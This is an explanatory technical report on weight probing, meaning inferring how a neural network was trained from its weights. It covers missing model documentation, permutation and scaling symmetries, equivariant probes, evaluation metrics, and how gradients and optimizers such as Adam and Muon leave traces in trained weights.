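# Probing neural network weights to learn how a model was trained

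## What it means to probe a model's weights

Weight probing means inferring how a neural network was trained from its weights, the numbers it learned during training. It is part of weight-space learning, a field in which researchers treat whole trained models as data. In a typical case, a user downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, finds code for loading it but no description, and wants to know what data it was trained on.

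*Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation* (2023) examines one such file, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes. A search based on the classifier's outputs matched 991 of those classes to individual categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Treated as an ImageNet classifier, the model correctly labelled 69.5% of the test images and 99.5% of the training images. The investigators strongly suspected that its makers had used ImageNet, and the gap supports this, since a model rarely does so much better on one of two similar sets of images unless it trained on that set. However, the method required the investigators to have the right dataset already. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, note that testing an undocumented model on many labelled samples is often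 impractical, because the relevant data may be unavailable or unknown.

Model documentation is often missing or incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 7.1% declared a training dataset in their metadata and 29.6% named a base model from which they were built. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67.04% of models had a model card, the repository's main form of documentation, with a median length of 238 words. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (2025) examined 1.2 million models and found that over 30% had no card and another 28.9% had an empty card or unfilled template. Some cards may name a training dataset that the metadata omits, so the 7.1% is best read as a lower bound on the share of models that disclose one. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes filling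 these gaps by inferring a model's properties and lineage from its weights.

### Networks, training runs and adapters

A neural network is a function built from layers. In the simplest design, each layer turns a list of numbers x into σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b is another list of numbers and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each row of W belongs to one neuron. The entries of every W and b are the network's weights, also called parameters, and θ stands for all of them joined into one long list. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, built such lists layer by layer for small image classifiers. For the networks that shared one fixed design, each list had 92,868 entries.

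A training run sets a model's weights. It begins with starting weights, which are usually random, then repeatedly takes a small batch of data, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts every weight slightly to lower that error. The loss function expresses the training objective, and the optimizer is the rule that turns the loss into a shift. The simplest optimizer subtracts η∇L(θ) from the weights θ, where ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights, the data and their order, the objective, the optimizer and its settings, and the number of steps, which together make up the model's training history.

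Most users start from pretrained weights rather than random ones. A developer first pretrains a model on a large, broad dataset, and others then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning can change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces how many numbers must be trained. It leaves a pretrained matrix W frozen and learns an update BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, the adapter has 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The fine-tuned layer then computes with W + BA. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reference Matters* that BA is itself the change from the pretrained weights, so anyone who downloads an adapter already has the effect of fine-tuning separated from the starting point.

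### Outputs, activations and weights

To learn how a model was trained, an investigator can look for signs in its outputs, its activations (the values its neurons take while it processes an input) or its weights. The three differ in what counts as one observation and in what an investigator can miss.

| Where to look | One data point | What must run | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | One input and the model's output | The whole model, once per input | Behaviour that the chosen inputs do not trigger |
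| Activations | One input and the internal values it produces | The model up to the chosen layer, once per input | Internal features that the chosen inputs do not activate |
| Weights | One whole model | Nothing, or a few multiplications by a weight matrix | Traces that unrelated differences between models obscure |

For some networks, no finite set of test inputs is enough to determine the function the network computes. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove this for networks built on ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For any finite set of test inputs, there are two different ReLU networks, each with only three hidden neurons, that agree on every input in the set. The proof uses the fact that three ReLU neurons can produce a triangular bump, ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b), where m is the midpoint of a and b. The bump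 is zero outside the interval from a to b, so if that interval falls between two neighbouring test inputs, no test detects it. They also show that for smooth (analytic) functions such as tanh, 2q + 1 generic inputs determine the whole function of a network with q weights, although that is far more inputs than investigators use in practice.

Atkinson (2024) argues in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that methods tied to a particular data distribution are vulnerable to "unknown unknowns", such as behaviour that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. Weights have an advantage here because, together with the architecture, they determine the output for every possible input. But this information may be hard to extract, and learning to extract it requires many models whose training histories are known. Atkinson therefore presents weight-based methods as a complement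 to activation-based ones.

### The prediction task

Suppose an investigator has N trained models, called the model population. Let θ(i) be the weights of model i and a(i) a known fact about it, such as the dataset it was trained on. The task is to use the N pairs (θ(i), a(i)) to learn a function g that correctly predicts a from θ for a model outside the population. Shin and colleagues and *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) state the task in nearly the same terms. Training g usually means minimizing the average of ℓ(g(θ(i)), a(i)), where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the truth. The fact can be a category, a set of yes-or-no answers, a number, or a list of numbers that encodes a text description.

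In one experiment, Atkinson took a small pretrained image network, reset about 400,000 of its 1.2 million weights, and retrained it to distinguish one ImageNet class from the other 999. Repeating this with randomly selected classes produced 60,000 models. Here θ(i) stands for the retrained weights, a(i) for the class, and g for a larger network that takes those weights as input. On held-out models, the best version of g ranked the correct class first 71.3% of the time.

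The known facts about each model are the hardest part to obtain. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) describes each model in a collection by its dataset, training settings and architecture. A laboratory can record all three for models it trains itself, but the dataset and training settings of a downloaded model may be unknown, so most investigators train their own populations of models.

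The models used to test g must come from training runs that contributed nothing to fitting it, partly because each model has so many weights. Eilertsen and colleagues had about 2,000 models of their fixed design for fitting g, each described by 92,868 numbers. With so few models relative to numbers, even a linear g can generally fit any assignment of labels, including a random one, so success on those models is no evidence that g will work on others.

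Dividing the files at random is not enough either, because g could score well by matching near-duplicates across the training and test sets. Eilertsen and colleagues saved the weights at 20 points in every run, and snapshots from one run share their starting weights, data and optimizer. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in an earlier collection, which had three runs for each combination of settings, differing only in their random seeds. They wanted to predict the gap between training and test performance, which had a variance of about 10⁻⁵ between such runs and 10⁻³ across the whole collection. A test model could therefore have almost the same gap as a model in g's training set with the same settings. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by training one network for each combination of settings. At a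 minimum, the training and test models must come from separate runs. To support a claim that g works for new datasets or architectures, the test models must also differ from the training models in those respects.

### Two meanings of "probe"

In most interpretability research, a probe is a classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines it as a function that maps a network's internal representation of an input to some property of that input. For example, a researcher might pass sentences through a sentiment model, record the activations, and train a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from them. This is an activation probe. Each of its data points is an input to a single network, and its score depends on the dataset chosen for probing.

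In much of the literature on model weights, a probe is an input to the model. ProbeGen, a method by Kahana and colleagues, learns inputs p₁ to pₖ, passes them through a model f, and trains a classifier C to predict a fact about the model from the outputs f(p₁) to f(pₖ). The inputs are called probes, although C is the part that resembles Belinkov's probe. *What Linear Probes Miss* uses "probe" for a vector that is multiplied by a single weight matrix.

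In this report, a weight probe is the whole predictor g, which takes one model and predicts a fact about it. A probe vector is an input that a method passes through a model or one of its matrices, and a probe response is the resulting output. A weight probe may or may not use probe vectors.

Belinkov's main caution, that successful prediction establishes only a correlation, applies to both kinds of classifier. A successful activation probe does not show whether the network uses the predicted property. A weight probe that identifies the optimizer shows that the weights vary with the optimizer within one population, but not which effect of the optimizer produced the difference.

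### Reading the weights or running the model

Some weight probes take the weights directly as input, while others only run the model and examine its outputs. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) calls the first approach mechanistic and the second functionalist, while *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms model-based and model-free. Kahana and colleagues compare the two approaches to analyzing unknown software, where an analyst can study the binary code or run it and watch what happens.

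A probe that reads a plain list of weights can treat two networks as different even when they compute the same function. This can happen, for example, through neuron permutation, a reordering of hidden neurons that changes the weights but not the function. A probe that only runs the model cannot distinguish two networks with exactly the same function, even if they compute it by different algorithms, as Herrmann and colleagues observe. It therefore cannot detect any part of the training history that affected the weights without affecting the function.

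Running the model still works well for many questions. In Herrmann and colleagues' hardest test, identifying the exact task a recurrent network was trained on, methods that ran the model clearly outperformed those that read its weights. Methods that run the model also suit models available only through an online interface. According to Kahana and colleagues, the main requirement for these methods is that inputs and outputs mean the same thing across models, which is not the case for classifiers that have different classes or the same classes in a different order.

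A third group of methods falls between the two. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) passes probe vectors through one hidden weight matrix X without running the full model. The paper's supplement calls this a blend of both approaches. It is closer to reading the weights than the word "probing" suggests, because if the probe vectors are the columns of the identity matrix, the responses are the columns of X. Such a method needs access to the weights and, unlike methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, is not automatically protected against neuron permutation.

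### Questions about training history

Research on training history addresses several distinct questions:

- Which model, if any, did the developers start from? *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) connects this question to attribution and legal disputes.
- What data did they use? An answer may be the name of a dataset, the categories it contained, or a substitute for it. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) takes the last route and selects text from a large corpus to stand in for unknown fine-tuning data.
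- What was the objective? Two image models, MAE and DINO, share an architecture, but MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images and DINO learned to give matching representations to different views of the same image.
- Which optimizer and settings did they choose? Eilertsen and colleagues varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, method of initialization and use of data augmentation, among other things.
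- In what order did the training data or stages come, and how long did training last?

A model's accuracy describes how well it performs, not how it was trained. Unterthiner and colleagues showed that simple statistics of the weights predict accuracy very well for small image classifiers. Accuracy is easy to confuse with facts about training because the two are correlated. In one of their collections, networks trained with plain gradient descent performed significantly worse than those trained with the Adam or RMSProp optimizers. A probe that detected only poor performance could therefore guess the optimizer better than chance without finding any trace specific to it.

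### Measuring success

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, means little without the rate that guessing would achieve. Atkinson's 71.3% is impressive because a random choice among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. Horwitz and colleagues report that one probe was 50.2% accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing gives 50%, so the probe learned essentially nothing. When some answers are more common than others, a stricter comparison is with a probe that always gives the most common answer. If 90% of the models in a collection were trained with Adam, a probe that always answers "Adam" is 90% accurate.

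AUC, short for area under the curve, is less sensitive to such imbalance. It applies when a probe gives each model a score for a yes-or-no question, and it equals the chance that a random positive model scores above a random negative one. With ten models of each kind there are 100 pairs, and a probe that scores the positive model higher in 90 of them has an AUC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. An AUC of 0 means every pair is in the wrong order, so the scores still separate the two groups perfectly but with the sign reversed.

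For quantities such as a learning rate or a test accuracy, researchers often report R² or a rank correlation. R² compares a probe's squared error with that of the best constant guess. It is 1 for perfect predictions and zero or below for a probe that does no better than the constant. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, depends only on order. It is the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for a random ranking. The two measures can disagree. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied their accuracy predictors to networks trained on other datasets, the predicted values moved away from the true ones, probably because average accuracy differs between datasets. The rankings remained more accurate, and the lowest τ in those transfers was 0.60, which means about four pairs out of five were in the right order.

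## Neuron permutations and which probes are unaffected by them

The hidden neurons in a layer have no natural order. Their order depends on the random starting weights, so two networks can compute the same function even though almost every entry in their weight lists differs. For a weight probe, this is nuisance variation, meaning a difference between models that is unrelated to the fact the probe is used to predict.

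### Swapping two neurons by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Neuron A has incoming weights 1 and 2 and a bias of 0. Neuron B has incoming weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 1. The output is twice A's value minus B's value. For the input (2, 1), neuron A computes 1·2 + 2·1 + 0 = 4 and neuron B computes 3·2 − 1·1 + 1 = 6, so the output is 2. We can permute the neurons by storing B before A and moving each neuron's connections with it.

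| Storage order | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Output for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1, 2), (3, −1) | 0, 1 | 2, −1 | 2·4 − 1·6 = 2 |
| B, A | (3, −1), (1, 2) | 1, 0 | −1, 2 | −1·6 + 2·4 = 2 |

Every position in the weight list now holds a different number. Each input still produces the same output, because the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order.

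In general, reordering the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on each entry separately, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and since Pᵀ undoes P, the new network computes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁), as before. *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry* (Jacobson, 2024) works through the same steps for three weight matrices, where the middle one is multiplied by a permutation matrix on each side. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) gives the general rule, which in the notation used here is W → PWQᵀ, where P reorders the matrix's output neurons and Q reorders its input neurons.

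A layer of h neurons has h! possible orders, and multiplying the counts for each layer gives the total for the network. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts this total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. For comparison, the paper estimates that the observable universe has at most 10⁸² atoms.

Distance between raw weight lists is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks are alike. The two versions of the small network are √46 ≈ 6.8 apart, although they compute the same function. Changing A's outgoing weight from 2 to 1 moves the first version a distance of only 1, but lowers its output for (2, 1) from 2 to −2. Averaging the weights of the two versions also changes the function, and the resulting network outputs 5 for (2, 1) instead of 2. A probe that gives each position in the list its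 own coefficient has the same problem, because in independently trained models the same position holds weights from unrelated neurons.

### Scaling, attention and LoRA

ReLU neurons can also be rescaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, does not change the network's function because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). With α = 10, neuron A has incoming weights 10 and 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, and it still contributes 0.2 × 40 = 8. *Swap and Scale*, an introductory post on these two symmetries, allows any non-zero α, but the identity does not hold for negative α. With α = −1, the input to neuron A's ReLU would be −4, so the neuron would contribute 0 and the network's output would fall from 2 to −6.

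*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of other components. Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In a transformer's attention heads, which compare positions in the input, the query and key weight matrices affect the result only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse has no effect. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 theorem that a plain tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, outside a negligible set of exceptional cases.

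LoRA adapters have the same kind of freedom as attention. For any invertible matrix G, BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A), so infinitely many pairs of thin matrices give the same update. But Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning on LoRAs* that adapters generally lack the neuron permutations of ordinary weights. This is because reordering the update without also reordering the frozen matrix W would change the function that W + BA computes.

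Multiplying out BA removes G, but it turns the 32,000 numbers of the earlier example back into a million. Putterman and colleagues compare several options that need less computation. The singular values of BA, which measure the strength of the update along its main directions, do not depend on G, but they also stay the same if B changes sign, which reverses the update. Aligning each adapter to a template removes G only when G is a rotation or reflection. Their own network, GL-net, compresses B and A separately to about 32 rows or columns before multiplying them, which keeps the result independent of G with much less computation. *W2T* (2026) uses the full singular value decomposition, which includes directions as well as strengths, as a standard form for the update.

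### Four remedies for neuron permutation

The simplest remedy is to describe each layer by statistics that don't depend on the order of its neurons. StatNN, the method of Unterthiner and colleagues, takes the mean, variance and five quantiles of each layer's weights, and the same for its biases. In the small network, the first-layer weights average 1.25 whichever neuron comes first. But these statistics don't show which weights belong to the same neuron. Giving A the incoming weights 1 and −1, and B the weights 3 and 2, would change the network's function without changing any of the statistics.

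A second approach builds the symmetry into the probe. A map F is invariant if reordering the neurons leaves its result unchanged, F(gθ) = F(θ), and equivariant if it reorders the result in the same way, F(gθ) = gF(θ), where g is any reordering. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) presents an early design of this kind. Roughly, an equivariant layer computes a new value for each weight from the old value and from averages over its row, its column and neighbouring layers, using the same formula for every neuron in a layer. After several such layers, a final average over neurons makes the prediction invariant. Graph networks also build in the symmetry, by treating neurons as nodes and weights as the edges between them. They repeatedly update each node with information from its neighbours, and the order in which the nodes are stored makes no difference.

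These architectures can use every individual weight, but they need a correct account of the symmetries and a lot of memory. Kozyra and Bronstein found that Neural Graphs, an established graph method, handles attention incorrectly because it permits some reorderings that change the function and excludes others that do not. A transformer with 85 million weights has about 84,000 neuron nodes, and comparing every pair of them takes a lot of memory. Their encoder instead compares "interfaces", which are groups of neuron positions that must share one order across all the matrices that touch them. The same transformer has only 301 interfaces.

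Kozyra and Bronstein tested the encoder on 1,200 small vision transformers of 100 designs. It ranked models by average loss with a Kendall's τ of 0.80 when their designs were absent from its training set, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier method. For designs larger than any in training, τ was 0.75, compared with 0.58. Models of the same design differed in learning rate and amount of training data, so their losses partly reflect training history, but Kozyra and Bronstein did not have the encoder predict those settings. Each result comes from a single training run of the encoder. The software that works out the symmetries rejects networks with rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use.

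An investigator can also change the training data instead of the probe, for example by training on many copies of each model with the neurons randomly reordered and the label unchanged. This keeps all the weights and works with any type of probe. It encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it, because a training set can include only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

The alternative is alignment, which reorders each model's neurons to match a reference model. Ainsworth and colleagues search for the order that brings one model's weight list closest to the other's, which is also the order with the largest dot product. For the two versions of the small network, the dot product is −2 as stored and 21 after swapping the neurons back, so the method keeps the neurons swapped. With two or more hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the others, and finding the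 best combination is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient algorithm solves every case. Their fastest method improves the order of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and usually finishes within minutes.

Aligning neurons before probing has two weaknesses. First, independently trained networks contain different neurons, so even the best order leaves some mismatch. After alignment, Ainsworth and colleagues could blend between two separately trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a small-image dataset, with no rise in loss, but the loss still rose for ImageNet classifiers. Second, pairwise matches can be inconsistent with each other. *Model Merging* (2026) found that a chain of pairwise reorderings that should lead back to the starting model ends at different weights. Its method avoids this by aligning all the models jointly to one shared order.

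Running the model on fixed inputs makes all of this unnecessary. As Kahana and colleagues explain, the order of the inputs, such as pixels, and of the outputs, such as class scores, is the same across models, and hidden neurons never appear in the data that the probe receives. Rescaling and the matrix G in LoRA also leave the responses unchanged, since neither changes the function. However, the probe misses any trace of training that is in the weights but does not affect the function.

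Kahana and colleagues compared three of these remedies. In the first two tasks below, each model is a tiny network trained to reproduce one image, and the probe must identify which of ten classes the image belongs to. In the third, the probe ranks small image classifiers by how well they generalize. The last two rows use 128 inputs each.

| Method | Handwritten digits, accuracy | Clothing, accuracy | Generalization, Kendall's τ |
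|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (StatNN) | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 |
| Graph network (Neural Graphs) | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 |
| Running the model, inputs learned directly | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 |
| Running the model, inputs from ProbeGen | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 |

Layer statistics lose structure, which hardly matters for ranking classifiers but is a serious problem when the probe must recover what the network learned. When a probe runs the model, the choice of inputs matters less than one might expect. On the clothing task, unoptimized random points gave 85.6%, better than inputs learned directly. Kozyra and Bronstein's encoder, which reads only the weights, later scored 98.2% on digits and 85.3% on clothing, so running the model no longer has a clear lead on these two tasks. The class of the image is a fact about the training data, but it is unusually easy to recover because the network's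 entire function is a copy of its training image.

### Probe vectors in a hidden layer

*What Linear Probes Miss* calls probing "inherently permutation-equivariant" because it characterizes networks by their input-output behaviour. This claim is only partly right for the paper's own method, which multiplies probe vectors by a single weight matrix from inside the network.

Let W be a hidden weight matrix with a row for each output neuron and a column for each input neuron, and let the columns of U be the probe vectors. The probe response is WU. If the output neurons change order, W becomes PW, where P is a permutation matrix, and the response becomes (PW)U = P(WU). This has the same rows in a new order, so the response is equivariant to permutations of the output neurons. If the input neurons change order, W becomes WQᵀ, where Q is also a permutation matrix, and the response becomes WQᵀU =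 W(QᵀU). This is the original matrix's response to probe vectors with shuffled entries, and in general it is not a reordering of WU.

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let the only probe vector be u = (1, 0). The response is (1, 3). Swapping the output neurons gives (3, 1), the same numbers in the opposite order. Swapping the input neurons changes the rows to (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the response becomes (2, −1), which is not a reordering of (1, 3).

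Reordering the previous layer's neurons does not affect a full run of the model, because the values from that layer are reordered too. If those values were z, they are now Qz, and WQᵀQz = Wz. A fixed probe vector does not come from the previous layer, so nothing cancels Qᵀ. The only vectors that every reordering leaves unchanged are those whose entries are all equal, and probing with them gives only the sum of each row of W. The first weight matrix of a network does not have this problem, because its inputs, such as pixels, have a fixed order.

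Reordering only the output neurons can still change the prediction, because the encoder that reads the response may depend on their order. In the example above, an encoder that reads only the first position gets 1 before the swap and 3 afterwards. An encoder that averaged over rows would discard the order, but the encoders used in practice do not. ProbeX (Horwitz and colleagues) passes each response z through Mσ(Vᵀz), where each row of the learned matrix V belongs to a fixed position in z. *What Linear Probes Miss* flattens the responses into one long list before a learned projection. The paper's second-order responses, which use WᵀW or WWᵀ, each cancel the order on one side of the matrix but not the other.

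A proposition by Horwitz and colleagues also implies that hidden-layer probing is not immune to permutation. They prove that, with enough probe vectors and linear encoders, hidden-layer probing can represent exactly the same predictors as a linear classifier applied to the raw entries of the matrix. Such a classifier has a separate coefficient for every entry, so reordering the rows or columns generally changes its output.

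Horwitz and colleagues expect hidden-layer probing to work because models fine-tuned from a common ancestor vary less in irrelevant ways, but they do not claim that it is immune to neuron permutations. LoRA adapters trained on the same base model benefit directly because the frozen weights fix the neuron order. Inserting an invertible matrix G between the LoRA factors B and A also leaves the response unchanged, since (BG)(G⁻¹A)U = BAU.

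### What permutation-respecting networks can compute

Building a symmetry into a probe restricts the functions it can compute, so it might rule out useful ones. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) settle much of this question for simple layered networks. They compare six leading designs and prove that five, including the main graph networks, can approximate the same set of functions. The sixth matches them when no two neurons in a hidden layer have the same bias.

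They also prove that permutation-respecting probes can approximate any continuous quantity that depends only on the function a network computes, such as its accuracy, as closely as desired on any bounded and closed set of weights. The proof builds on a finding from *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* that such a probe can simulate the network it is given on any chosen input. Therefore, if no probe of this type can distinguish two sets of weights, the two networks must give the same outputs. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) proves that graph networks can also reproduce StatNN's layer statistics, so in principle they lose none of the information StatNN uses.

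Some quantities, including some traces of training, don't depend on neuron order but do depend on more than the function a network computes. Dayan and colleagues find that standard permutation-respecting probes can't capture all of them. They construct two networks with weights of 0 and 1 that no such probe can distinguish, even though their second-layer matrices have different ranks. Similarly, two 4 × 4 matrices of zeros and ones can both have exactly two ones in every row and column, yet have ranks 2 and 3. A graph network in which each neuron only collects information from its neighbours computes the same features for every neuron in both cases.

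The gap closes when the neurons in each layer are distinguishable, for instance because they have different biases. The probe can then sort the neurons by bias, which puts every reordered copy of a network in the same order, and compute any continuous function of the sorted weights. Dayan and colleagues looked for distinct biases in 60,000 small networks that each encode a handwritten digit. At full precision, every network had distinct biases within each layer. When the researchers rounded the biases to 12 bits, 72.7% of the networks still did, and at 8 bits only 0.6% did. Allowing the probe to sort by the size of each neuron's incoming weights instead raised the 8-bit figure to roughly 80%, but at 6 bits and below many networks still failed every test. The theory therefore fits ordinary trained weights much better than heavily compressed ones. Many transformer matrices have no biases, so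 a version for transformers sorts attention coordinates by the size of their weights.

These theorems establish which functions a probe can represent, but not which ones it will learn from a few thousand models. In Kozyra and Bronstein's comparison, two designs that Dayan and colleagues prove equally expressive scored 85.7% and 94.7% on the digit task. No probe can recover a fact that the weights do not determine, such as which of two different training runs produced them when both runs end at identical weights.

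Making a probe respect more symmetries can remove evidence of how a model was trained. Tran and colleagues argue that a probe's prediction should depend only on the function a network computes, which would mean ignoring scaling as well as permutation. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) builds scaling into a graph network. In Kozyra and Bronstein's comparison, this method reached 80.8% on the clothing task, against 74.8% for the best earlier graph method that respected only permutations. The class of the encoded image depends on the function, but some training settings act on the weights directly. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights a little at every step, and a probe that ignores scale discards part of that evidence. Neuron order can also be evidence. Fine-tuned models usually keep their ancestor's neuron order, so investigators can use it to build a statistical test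 of shared ancestry.

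## How training leaves traces in the weights

A weight probe can work only if different training histories produce different weights and the differences recur across models. For a single layer, the gradient formula shows where these differences come from.

### Gradients as products of errors and inputs

A linear layer computes its output z = Wh from its input h. A small increase in the weight Wᵢⱼ affects only the output zᵢ, which changes by hⱼ times as much. The slope of the loss L with respect to Wᵢⱼ is therefore gᵢhⱼ, where gᵢ is the slope of L with respect to zᵢ. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product ghᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢhⱼ. The vector g is the error signal, which shows how the layer's output would have to change to reduce the loss.

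Plain gradient descent subtracts ηghᵀ at each step, so the total change over a training run is

ΔW = −η Σₜ gₜhₜᵀ,

where t counts the steps. Each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the inputs h₁, h₂ and so on. In other words, the rows lie in the span of the layer's inputs, and by the same argument the columns lie in the span of the error signals. Training on batches replaces each outer product with an average of several, which does not alter this conclusion.

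Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this mathematics to work on single-layer networks in the 1960s. They rewrite the trained layer's output for a new input h as W₀h − η Σₜ gₜ(hₜ·h), where W₀ is the starting matrix. Each training input hₜ affects the output in proportion to its dot product with h. If h is orthogonal to every training input, the layer gives the same output as before training.

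In a network's first layer, the input h is the data. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it receive no gradient. For the same reason, the input embedding of a word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data can stay unchanged. In deeper layers, h is the output of earlier layers, which also change during training, so h is less directly connected to the data. If the dataset is large and varied, the inputs may also span every direction. In that case the span rules nothing out, and the evidence is how much the weights changed along each direction.

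### Two datasets and a 2 × 2 matrix

Suppose W starts as the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target, so g is the output minus the target, and the learning rate is 0.1. Dataset A contains one example with input (1, 2), and dataset B contains one example with input (2, −1). The target is (3, 1) in both cases.

For dataset A, the first output is (1, 2) and the error signal is (−2, 1). The first step therefore adds a matrix with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.1, −0.2). Each later step is half the size of the one before, so the total change approaches twice the first step. The same calculation for dataset B gives a different matrix.

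| Dataset | Input | Rows of the total change | Rows of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.8), (−0.2, −0.4) | (1.4, 0.8), (−0.2, 0.6) |
| B | (2, −1) | (0.4, −0.2), (0.8, −0.4) | (1.4, −0.2), (0.8, 0.6) |

Each layer now gives the correct output for its own training example. Every row of the first change is a multiple of (1, 2), and every row of the second is a multiple of (2, −1), so anyone who knows the starting matrix can work out the direction of the training input. The final matrices alone are not enough, because neither row of the first one points along (1, 2). Because the two inputs are orthogonal, the layer trained on A still outputs (2, −1) for B's input.

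### How the optimizer changes the trace

Many optimizers modify the gradient before applying it. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step, which keeps the rows in the span of the inputs. Adam divides each entry of the step by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each entry. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, keeps the main directions of the accumulated gradient but makes their strengths roughly equal.

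The table below shows the first step each rule would take in the example, with the same learning rate of 0.1 and idealized versions of Adam and Muon.

| Optimizer | First change on dataset A | First change on dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4), (−0.1, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.1), (0.4, −0.2) |
| Adam | (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1), (0.1, −0.1) |
| Muon | (0.04, 0.08), (−0.02, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.02), (0.08, −0.04) |

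With Adam, the two datasets still produce different steps, but the step no longer shows the direction (1, 2), because an input of (1, 3) with the same target would have produced the same step. Muon's step is smaller than gradient descent's but has the same direction, because the gradient from a single example has only one direction to strengthen or weaken.

The gradient of a real batch has many directions, a few much stronger than the rest, and Muon leaves a distinctive trace in weights trained on such gradients. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, with Muon and with AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, and compared the stable rank of the resulting matrices. Stable rank is Σσᵢ²/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and it indicates how many strong directions a matrix has. Singular values of 3, 3 and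 3 give a stable rank of 3, while 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2.

Across all of GPT-2's linear layers, the stable rank averaged 65.75 after training with AdamW and 114.72 after training with Muon. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stable rank is higher with Muon because each Muon update has nearly full rank and the final weights accumulate these updates.

This difference recurs across training runs. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon produced more evenly spread singular values than Adam throughout training and across random starting weights. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher stable ranks with Muon at most layers of three architectures for classifying 3D shapes. A classifier could therefore use singular values to help predict the optimizer.

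However, the size of the difference depends on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW sharply reduced stable rank in a small language model but not in a small image model, while Muon preserved it in both. A low stable rank is therefore some evidence that a language model was trained with AdamW, but a cutoff chosen on language models could fail on image models.

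Some training settings may leave little trace of their own. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training runs at equal training loss instead of after an equal number of steps. Most of the differences between runs with different learning rates disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate mainly determined how far training progressed. Runs still differed clearly depending on how strongly the optimizer rescaled each weight's gradient, as Adam does. These measurements concern the updates during training, so they only suggest what a probe would find in the final weights.

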